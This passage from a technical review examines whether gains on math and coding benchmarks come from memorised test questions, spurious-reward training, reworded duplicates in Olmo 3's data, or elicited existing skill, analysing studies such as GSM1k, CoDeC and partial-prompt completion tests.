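The template affects the quality of the model's solutions as well as their formatting. Shao and colleagues tried several prompts on the untrained 7B model, including a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. The filler raised the score from 49.4% to 68.8%, the highest of any prompt they tried. The share of answers that the marking program could read rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%. If unreadable answers count as wrong, accuracy among the readable ones rose from about 63% to 82%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come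 from better solutions, even though the filler contained no advice about mathematics.

### Completing questions from memory

The template explains the low starting score, but not why the model does so well without one. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the MATH-500 questions during pretraining, so they tested it with only the beginning of each question. The partial-prompt completion rate is the share of questions for which the model writes the missing part exactly. They also computed ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit for matching words in the right order. Partial-prompt answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's continuation contains the correct answer to the full question.

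One MATH-500 question asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n can be any divisor of 24 except 1. Wu and colleagues gave two models only the first 40% of the question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The number 2²⁴ can't be inferred from those words. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, worked through it and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question about divisors, with multiple-choice answers, and chose 16.

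The table gives exact completion rates, in percent, when the models saw the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is strong evidence that the pretraining data contained many MATH-500 questions. Some endings are easy to guess, but the Llama result suggests that lucky guesses complete only a few percent of questions. The two AIME contests also support this conclusion, because they have the same format and differ only in date. Qwen2.5-Math exactly completed six of the 30 questions from the earlier contest and none of the 30 from the later one.

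The evidence about answers is a little weaker. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. But Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly in this setup, so it was unlikely to do well on partial ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy fell by about two thirds, from 43.6% on complete questions to 15.0% on partial ones, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell by about a quarter, from 72.2% to 53.6%.

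Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3, the next generation. Qwen3-4B-Base completed 21.8% of the MATH-500 questions exactly, Qwen3-8B-Base 32.0% and Qwen3-14B-Base 43.6%, so larger models recalled more. None completed a question from LiveMathBench. The versions Alibaba trained further as assistants completed far fewer MATH-500 questions, 5.2% at 4B and 5.8% at 8B. They may have forgotten the questions, but an assistant is also less likely to continue a user's unfinished sentence. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that an assistant model's score does not depend on recall.

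### Random rewards on new arithmetic

If recall explains the random-reward gains, they should disappear on questions that no model has seen. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They called the resulting benchmark RandomCalculation. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

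which equals about 8586.000365. A model will almost never match so many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely be positive. For an answer a and a true value b, the correct reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns almost 1 and an answer of 8600 almost 0.5.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 problems for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 answers from the model before this training. Random rewards and rewards for common wrong answers gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on ten-step problems. An inverted reward, which favoured worse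 answers, made performance collapse. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, but it never passed the best of 16 answers it gave before training.

Recall cannot explain the improvement from correct rewards, because the test problems were new. Picking the best of the model's usual answers would not be enough to produce it either. However, the improvement was shown on only one narrow kind of problem, the same kind used in training. Because answers could earn partial credit, the curve measures how close they were to the true value, which is not quite the same as the share of problems solved.

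As a test of recall, though, the experiment has a weakness, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. This weakens Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the experiment rules out the rival explanation, that Qwen's strong mathematics lets it benefit from any reward. A competition problem usually requires finding a method, after which the calculation is short, whereas in RandomCalculation the method is obvious and the model must do many exact operations without a slip. Writing Python may help a model organise a competition problem, but it is little use for a long decimal calculation if the model has to make up the program's output.

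Their account of the mechanism raises the same problem. They adopt the clipping explanation and observe that the model assigns high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, but often only about 0.5 to the numbers in ten-step calculations. Random rewards would then strengthen the MATH-500 answers but would not affect the calculations. This argument depends on the model's confidence, which can come from skill as well as memory. A fairer test would use new competition problems that the model already solves with confidence about half the time.

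### What changes inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As training with incorrect rewards went on, perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, it rose on both. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen pattern as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer, formed at the expense of general language ability.

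To locate the shortcut, Yan and colleagues copied internal values from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often treat as a store of knowledge, recovered more than copying from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to it. They could also raise or lower the score on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers.

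These experiments make a good case that specific parts of the network are responsible for the gain, but they are less convincing about what the gain consists of. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That group would also include questions the model newly solved by switching to Python or by coping better with the template. Their uncontaminated comparison, LiveMathBench, is also much harder. The untrained model solves about 7% of it, so one would expect the correct answers to remain unpredictable whether or not memory was involved.

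Yan and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by repeating the partial-prompt test on the newly solved questions, before and after training. The trained model was better at completing MATH-500 questions and answering them from a fragment, but showed no clear improvement on the same test with LiveMathBench questions. Since a fragment often leaves out information needed for the solution, this result links the training more directly to recall. They suggest that better formatting and existing ability, rather than memory, explain the small gain on LiveMathBench, which came from the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

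### Gains without clipping and outside Qwen

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and contamination as explanations. They repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping.

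That ratio is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages out to zero over many updates, while the clipping part always favours the same tokens. The clipping part can therefore have a larger total effect even if it is much smaller in each update. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence than the ratio, and they fit the occasional high scores that Shao and colleagues saw. Clipping may make an improvement more likely without being necessary for it.

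To test whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards, Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score collapsed. The score also rose with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had probably seen the test questions, gained less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's strength on the training questions matters more than whether it has already seen the test questions.

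The Llama result shows that random rewards can help outside the Qwen family, but it doesn't rule out recall, because Chen and colleagues describe both the underlying Llama model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500. The model may also have learned to finish more of its long solutions within the token limit, which would raise the score without any new mathematical ability.

Their theory of why strong models benefit also leaves a gap. Suppose n of the G answers to a question are correct. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the reinforcement due to the correct answers is lost, on average, when the rewards are random. The loss is

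n(G − n) / G.

With 16 answers, this expression equals 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Strong models therefore lose less, and the random variation around the average is also smaller, which would explain why their training is steadier. But the expression also gives the total reinforcement that correct rewards would have supplied. With random rewards, a model loses all of it on average, and strong models lose less only because they had less to gain. The formula explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they would improve it.

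*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) describes pairs of learners that receive identical answers and identical random rewards. Both learners in a pair get the same mislabelled answers, so something else must cause any difference between them. The paper also notes that the effect of random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math depends on the training questions. The model improves when it trains on mathematics, but with prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, it barely improves on MATH and gets worse on AMC. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly links surprising reinforcement learning results to how well the model already suits the task.

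### Recall or elicitation

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and treats the question as open. These explanations can be compatible, because clipping concerns how training strengthens a habit, while recall and elicitation concern which habit it strengthens.

Recall is a well-supported explanation for the gains on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math can reproduce more than half of the questions from their beginnings. It also explains why random rewards helped on AIME 2024 but did little on AIME 2025, though each contest has only 30 questions, so the difference could partly be noise.

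Other results, most clearly those on Minerva, are hard to explain by recall alone. Yan and colleagues chose Minerva, along with MATH-500, because it showed the largest changes under spurious rewards. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva question, it completed only 0.4% of the questions. The model could have remembered solutions without remembering the questions' wording, but the completion tests provide no evidence of this.

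The template also lowers scores on new questions. When Wu and colleagues removed it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, averaged over 16 answers per question, rose from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. The first difference is about four times its standard error from sampling. If a template suppresses ability on questions that the model cannot have memorised, then training that overcomes the template restores some real ability. Shao and colleagues also found that the model could still answer common benchmark questions after they changed the numbers, which it could not do by recalling stored answers. It could do so by recalling a stored method, but there is no sharp line between that and being able to solve a type of problem.

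Recall and elicitation probably both contribute to the MATH-500 gains, but their shares are unknown. One way to estimate them would be to split the 500 questions into those the untrained model can complete from a fragment and those it cannot, then compare the gains. If recall were the main cause, most of the gain would come from the first group, whereas elicitation would raise scores in both groups.

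Neither explanation implies that random rewards teach new mathematics, so they are useful as a control. The final version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including them when testing any new training method. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards gained 7.7 points more than random ones on MATH-500. That difference is a better starting estimate of what the information in the reward contributed than the full 29.1-point gain from correct rewards, though the effects may not be additive. Correct labels still have a clear advantage, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns against concluding from such experiments that wrong labels do no harm.

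Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, so outside researchers can only infer from the model's behaviour which questions the data contained and whether the solutions were included. Shao and colleagues included OLMo2 partly because its training data are public, so researchers can search them for the origins of the model's behaviour.

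## Reworded test questions in the training data of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has also published the training data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo2. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched this data for reworded test questions, which ordinary filters miss. They then trained models on reworded questions to see how much scores would rise, and whether they would also rise on questions without a duplicate in the training data.

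### What counts as a duplicate

An exact duplicate reproduces a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate may look quite different, but learning to solve it teaches a model enough to solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

One of their examples involves MBPP, a set of Python exercises for beginners. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. An item in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data asks for the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second, and the same short algorithm solves both.

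This definition of a duplicate is broad. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted by type 1,150 duplicates of problems from the competitive programming site CodeForces. About a quarter were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language, while 63.2% posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves. For MBPP, the share posing a different problem was 42.9%. Many people would call some of this ordinary learning, since programmers also learn an algorithm from one problem and use it on another.

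### Searching the corpus

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data used to turn the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets with the highest similarity. They gave 100 of these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which judged whether each was a duplicate. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs that the first judge had accepted.

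Similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates. Almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were.

To measure the judge's errors, they labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test item was a special case of the training item. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

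Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Spiesberger and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because the judge misses many duplicates and the search covered little of the pretraining data.

However, false alarms can also inflate a count of items with at least one duplicate. The first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, comparing an item with 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time. The second check should remove many of these errors. The MBPP result is safe even without it, because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of items. For CodeForces that figure was only 28.4%, so the 75.9% depends more on the judge. The judge accepted no unrelated CodeForces pairs, but the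 hand-labelled sample included only 23 such problems.

A duplicate problem may also come with a bad solution. In one published example, a CodeForces game, Bob tries to limit how many cakes Alice eats, but the accompanying code in the training data has him choose the moves that help her most.

### What the filters missed

Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings, such as sequences of 13 consecutive words or tokens (13-grams). Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed.

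| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed (%) | MBPP duplicates removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The Olmo team had already filtered the corpus, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to find before this comparison. The low figures therefore apply to what remains after ordinary filtering, and the same filters might do better on raw data.

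The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to the leaked puzzles. But an earlier training stage had raised the score from 18% to 28.4%, and they found no ZebraLogic duplicates in that stage's data.

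### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks (MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP) in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on copies or rewritten versions of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark for each: TrueDetective for MuSR, the science questions of ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and the HumanEval programming test for MBPP.

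Each of MuSR's murder mysteries is a long story with two suspects, generated from a tree of facts. To make the most heavily altered duplicates, the researchers changed all the facts about the innocent suspect and generated a new story. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they used new wordings and new Python solutions.

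| Benchmark | Training items | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0 before training) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 (28.3 before) |
| | Most altered duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (36.9 before) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 (50.1 before) |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (46.4 before) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 (55.3 before) |
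| | New wordings and solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, scores on both the seen and unseen halves rose by 20 points or more while the control stayed flat, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. Recall of particular stories can't explain it, because the unseen half rose as much as the seen half. More likely, the model learned how this kind of story works. If so, new mysteries from the same generator might have helped as much as the duplicates did.

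Some of the gain also came from training on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6% on these mysteries. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the reasoning instead, Olmo reached only about 82%.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that duplication matters, not similarity of topic, because training on the corpus texts closest to MuSR barely changed the score. But even the closest texts in the corpus weren't much like MuSR (the highest similarity was about 0.4), so this comparison can't separate the effect of training on duplicates from the effect of training on new problems of the same kind.

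The lack of change on the control test, TrueDetective, is also weak evidence. Olmo scored 28.3% on it, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that can barely do a test may improve at part of the task without a visible change in its score.

The pattern was different on ZebraLogic, where training on exact copies raised scores on both halves but training on paraphrases made little difference. Combining all three kinds of rewriting lowered the score to about 28%, and training on the closest non-duplicate texts lowered it to 22.9%. Fine-tuning itself may have made the model worse at solving puzzles, in which case the paraphrases helped more than their nearly unchanged scores suggest. The leaked puzzles make the result harder to interpret, because the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" items.

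Training on the MBPP duplicates also raised the score on a different benchmark, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the rise is about twice the standard error of the difference. Training on exact copies did not raise the HumanEval score. An earlier draft, *soft contamination*, suggests that the duplicates were varied enough that the model had to generalize somewhat. Opus had written several solutions to each task, with a comment explaining almost every line, so the data may simply have been good teaching material.

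All these experiments used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Full fine-tuning might change the size of the gains or how far they transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that any limits of LoRA apply equally to every condition. That supports the comparisons between kinds of training data, but LoRA may still have kept the control scores flat. The HumanEval gain does show that LoRA allows some transfer.

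### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on half a benchmark gives a model a far higher concentration of benchmark material than it would get by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated the natural rate from MBPP, where 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were semantic duplicates. That gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item.

They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. In the contaminated version, 500 of these examples were semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. A third version used exact copies instead. The table gives accuracy on the unseen half of the mysteries after ten passes through the data.

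| Model | Before training | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates therefore added 9.9 to 11.4 points on questions that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. All three differences are statistically significant. Both Qwen models scored 99% or more on the seen half after fine-tuning on exact copies, so they had practically memorised the answers.

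The Olmo result is the least secure because more than half of the final gap comes from a decline in the clean model. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on unseen items and the contaminated model scored 56.5%. The clean model then fell by 6.4 points to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. The Qwen results don't depend on such a decline, because the clean Qwen models improved with training. Scores on TrueDetective stayed flat for Olmo but rose modestly for the contaminated Qwen3-8B, so that model's gain may not have been entirely shallow.

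The search found duplicates at the rate used in this experiment only for MBPP. It found far fewer for CodeForces problems and none for MuSR, the benchmark tested here. The rate seems high even for MBPP. If each of the 257 test items had 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, about 10% of the training data would duplicate a test item, unless many examples matched several items. The experiment shows what duplicates can do at this rate, but the rate would probably be lower for a harder benchmark.

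### Reworded mathematics problems

None of the benchmarks in the study tests mathematics, so the size of the effect on MATH-500 or AIME is unknown. However, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports finding such duplicates of MATH-500 problems in data being prepared for training NVIDIA's models. Several problems had been translated into Chinese, and some of these also asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, which changes an answer of 3/7 to 10. These versions shared almost no word sequences with the originals, so a language model was needed to identify them. They were removed before training.

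Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* had already noted in 2024 that many problems in the MATH training set have concepts or structures very similar to those in test sets. The team excluded such problems and used 13-gram matching on its data, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B can still recite many MATH-500 questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026) reported that contamination checks become unreliable on reasoning models, so examining the finished model is not a dependable alternative to searching the data.

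### When practice for the test is legitimate

Some researchers would answer that developers should bring every common task into training. If a model handles the tasks people give it, it may not matter how far its skill extends beyond them. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid goal, but they say developers who pursue it should state openly that they have given up the usual separation between training and test data. They add that even a model that fills the gaps between its training examples perfectly may not match one that can handle new kinds of problem. How much that difference matters in practice depends on how often users bring problems unlike those in training, which these experiments did not measure.

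In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) also regard such preparation as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Training on the test task means using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark when training a model, for example by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. It requires no test questions. They are concerned that models receive different amounts of such training, which distorts comparisons.

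They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. To compare older and newer models at equal pretraining compute, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is chance accuracy. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

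They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the difference between the two groups shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. The Qwen 1.5 family had looked better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but after this fine-tuning all three families scored about the same for a given amount of compute.

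Two further results suggest that practice mattered more than leaked questions. When the researchers trained only older models on the task data, they recreated a lead of similar size, and training all the models on it removed that lead. They also tested models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Newer models had no clear lead when the answer was taken to be the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions listed lettered options. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats.

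*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version of the adjustment that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. This version also brought model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, closer together.

The adjustment measures how good a starting point a base model is, not what the model can do now. If newer models learned to solve word problems during pretraining, they can still solve them, even if an older model could learn to do the same from a few hundred thousand examples. The method also worked less well on the hardest MATH problems, where it reduced the newer models' lead only from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their training data, which contained less formal notation, did not match those problems well enough.

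Practice also does not account for all the progress of small models. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B in these tests, and Meta had used a similar amount of compute to pretrain each. It had trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion.

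## Small models on new and altered questions

Most developers keep their training data private, so outside researchers can't search it for duplicates as they did for Olmo 3. They can instead test the model on questions it has not seen, by writing new ones, altering old ones or using problems from the next contest. If a gain came from recalling test questions, it should disappear on these tests.

### A newly written match for GSM8K

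Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new word problems designed to match GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems, then wrote new ones that took a given number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each problem, and the researchers dropped it if the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Because models do worse with larger numbers even when a problem is otherwise identical, the researchers also discarded problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

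People could hardly tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In a separate 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, but 14 people are too few to detect a difference in difficulty of a few percent. The new problems are probably not harder, and the stronger evidence for this is that Anthropic's Claude models scored slightly higher on GSM1k.

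Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did worse on the new problems, whatever its size, and the Gemma, Yi, Xwin and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, scored 6 points lower. Noise is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because the standard error of a difference between two tests of this length is about 2 points.

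Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B. At most about a tenth of its GSM8K score therefore depended on the original questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an overfitted model can still reason, though less well than its benchmark score suggests.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test questions tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so recall of those questions may explain part of the losses, but other causes probably contributed.

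The strongest models showed almost no loss. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for its largest model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the test. A simpler possible explanation is that a leaked answer helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong. Either way, a leak would distort a small model's score more than a large one's.

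GSM1k copies the style of GSM8K closely, so it can't detect a gain that is limited to that style.

### Altering existing questions

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates whose details can vary. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the numbers lowered the scores of all the models tested.

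A drop of this kind could have causes other than memorisation. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which is why Zhang and colleagues matched the size of the answers. The original questions are also a small sample. Suppose a researcher makes templates from 100 problems, and a model solves 85% of all possible versions. Its score on the 100 originals can then have a standard error of up to

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036,

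or 3.6 points, however many new versions the researcher generates. A loss of 2 or 3 points in one model could therefore mean only that it was lucky on the originals. Luck is a less likely explanation when every model loses points, but harder arithmetic could still lower all their scores.

MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark, makes larger changes to MATH problems. Yang and colleagues cite losses of 16.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both proprietary models. These losses are too large to come from a few unlucky questions, but changing a problem so that it needs a different solution may also make it harder. To separate the effect of added difficulty from that of having seen the original problems, a researcher would need people, or a model that had never seen MATH, to attempt both versions.

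*MathArena* raises the opposite objection, that an altered problem may still be too familiar because it usually needs the same kind of reasoning as the original. A model that has memorised a problem's method but not its answer would pass a test that changes only the numbers.

### Ten worked examples

A gain can also carry over to new questions even when the model has learned no new mathematics. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten worked solutions for 20 passes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's assistant version of the same model, wrote the solutions. The researchers then damaged the examples in various ways to see what the model was learning from them.

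| Ten training examples | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 | 62.6 |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Answers only | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Five random sets of ten correct solutions gave an average score of 81.0% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Adding more examples barely helped. On four of the tests, the average rose from 62.4% with two examples from each source to 65.3% with ten, and larger sets, of up to 2,500, did no better.

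Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned a format and did not improve its reasoning. They use "format" to mean the whole practice of solving a problem step by step, not just putting the answer in a box. Ten examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and wrong answers in them did almost no harm. But disrupting the steps lowered the MATH-500 score by 11 points, so the order and content of the reasoning mattered. "Elicitation" describes the result better than "format imitation", because the model must already have been able to carry out the steps.

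The size of the gain also depends on the base model's score, which varies between measurements. Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% on MATH-500 for the same base model when they gave it only the question, which would leave a gain of about 12 points instead of 27. On College Math, a set of university problems, Yang and colleagues report a base model score of 21.6% in one table and 37.5% in another.

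The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained even more on MATH-500, rising from 35.4% to 71.8%, but small models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.4% to 16.4%, while Meta's assistant version scored 50.8%. DeepSeek-Math-7B stayed at 12.4%, against 45.6% for its assistant version. Yang and colleagues suggest that weaker models lack the ability to use the examples. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek-Math well, since its developers had measured 36.2% for the base model on the full MATH benchmark, so it had ability that ten examples failed to bring out. The Qwen2.5-Math result therefore may not hold for small models in general.

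### Contamination scores for four small models

Researchers can also look for signs of earlier exposure without changing the questions. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed a score called CoDeC, which measures how a model's predictions change when it first reads other items from the same dataset. For each item x, they compute

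Δ(x) = log-probability of x after other items − log-probability of x alone,

averaged over the tokens of x. The score is the share of items for which Δ is negative.

An example from a dataset that is new to a model helps it predict the next item, because the example shows what that item will look like. If the model was trained on the dataset, the example adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. CoDeC, which uses this difference, separated datasets used in training from unseen ones almost perfectly in 13 models with known training data.

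However, the score measures familiarity with a kind of text, so it can be high even if the model never saw the particular questions. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, its score was also high on the MMLU questions they had left out. They therefore warn that a high score doesn't prove that a benchmark was in the training data. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%. They treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

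Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied CoDeC to four small models in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. Their comparison model was Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predate both MATH and GSM8K. The Llama and Falcon models are assistant versions.

| CoDeC score (%) | MATH | GSM8K | iGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (comparison) | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
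| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-3B | 70.8 | 78.1 | 1.3 |

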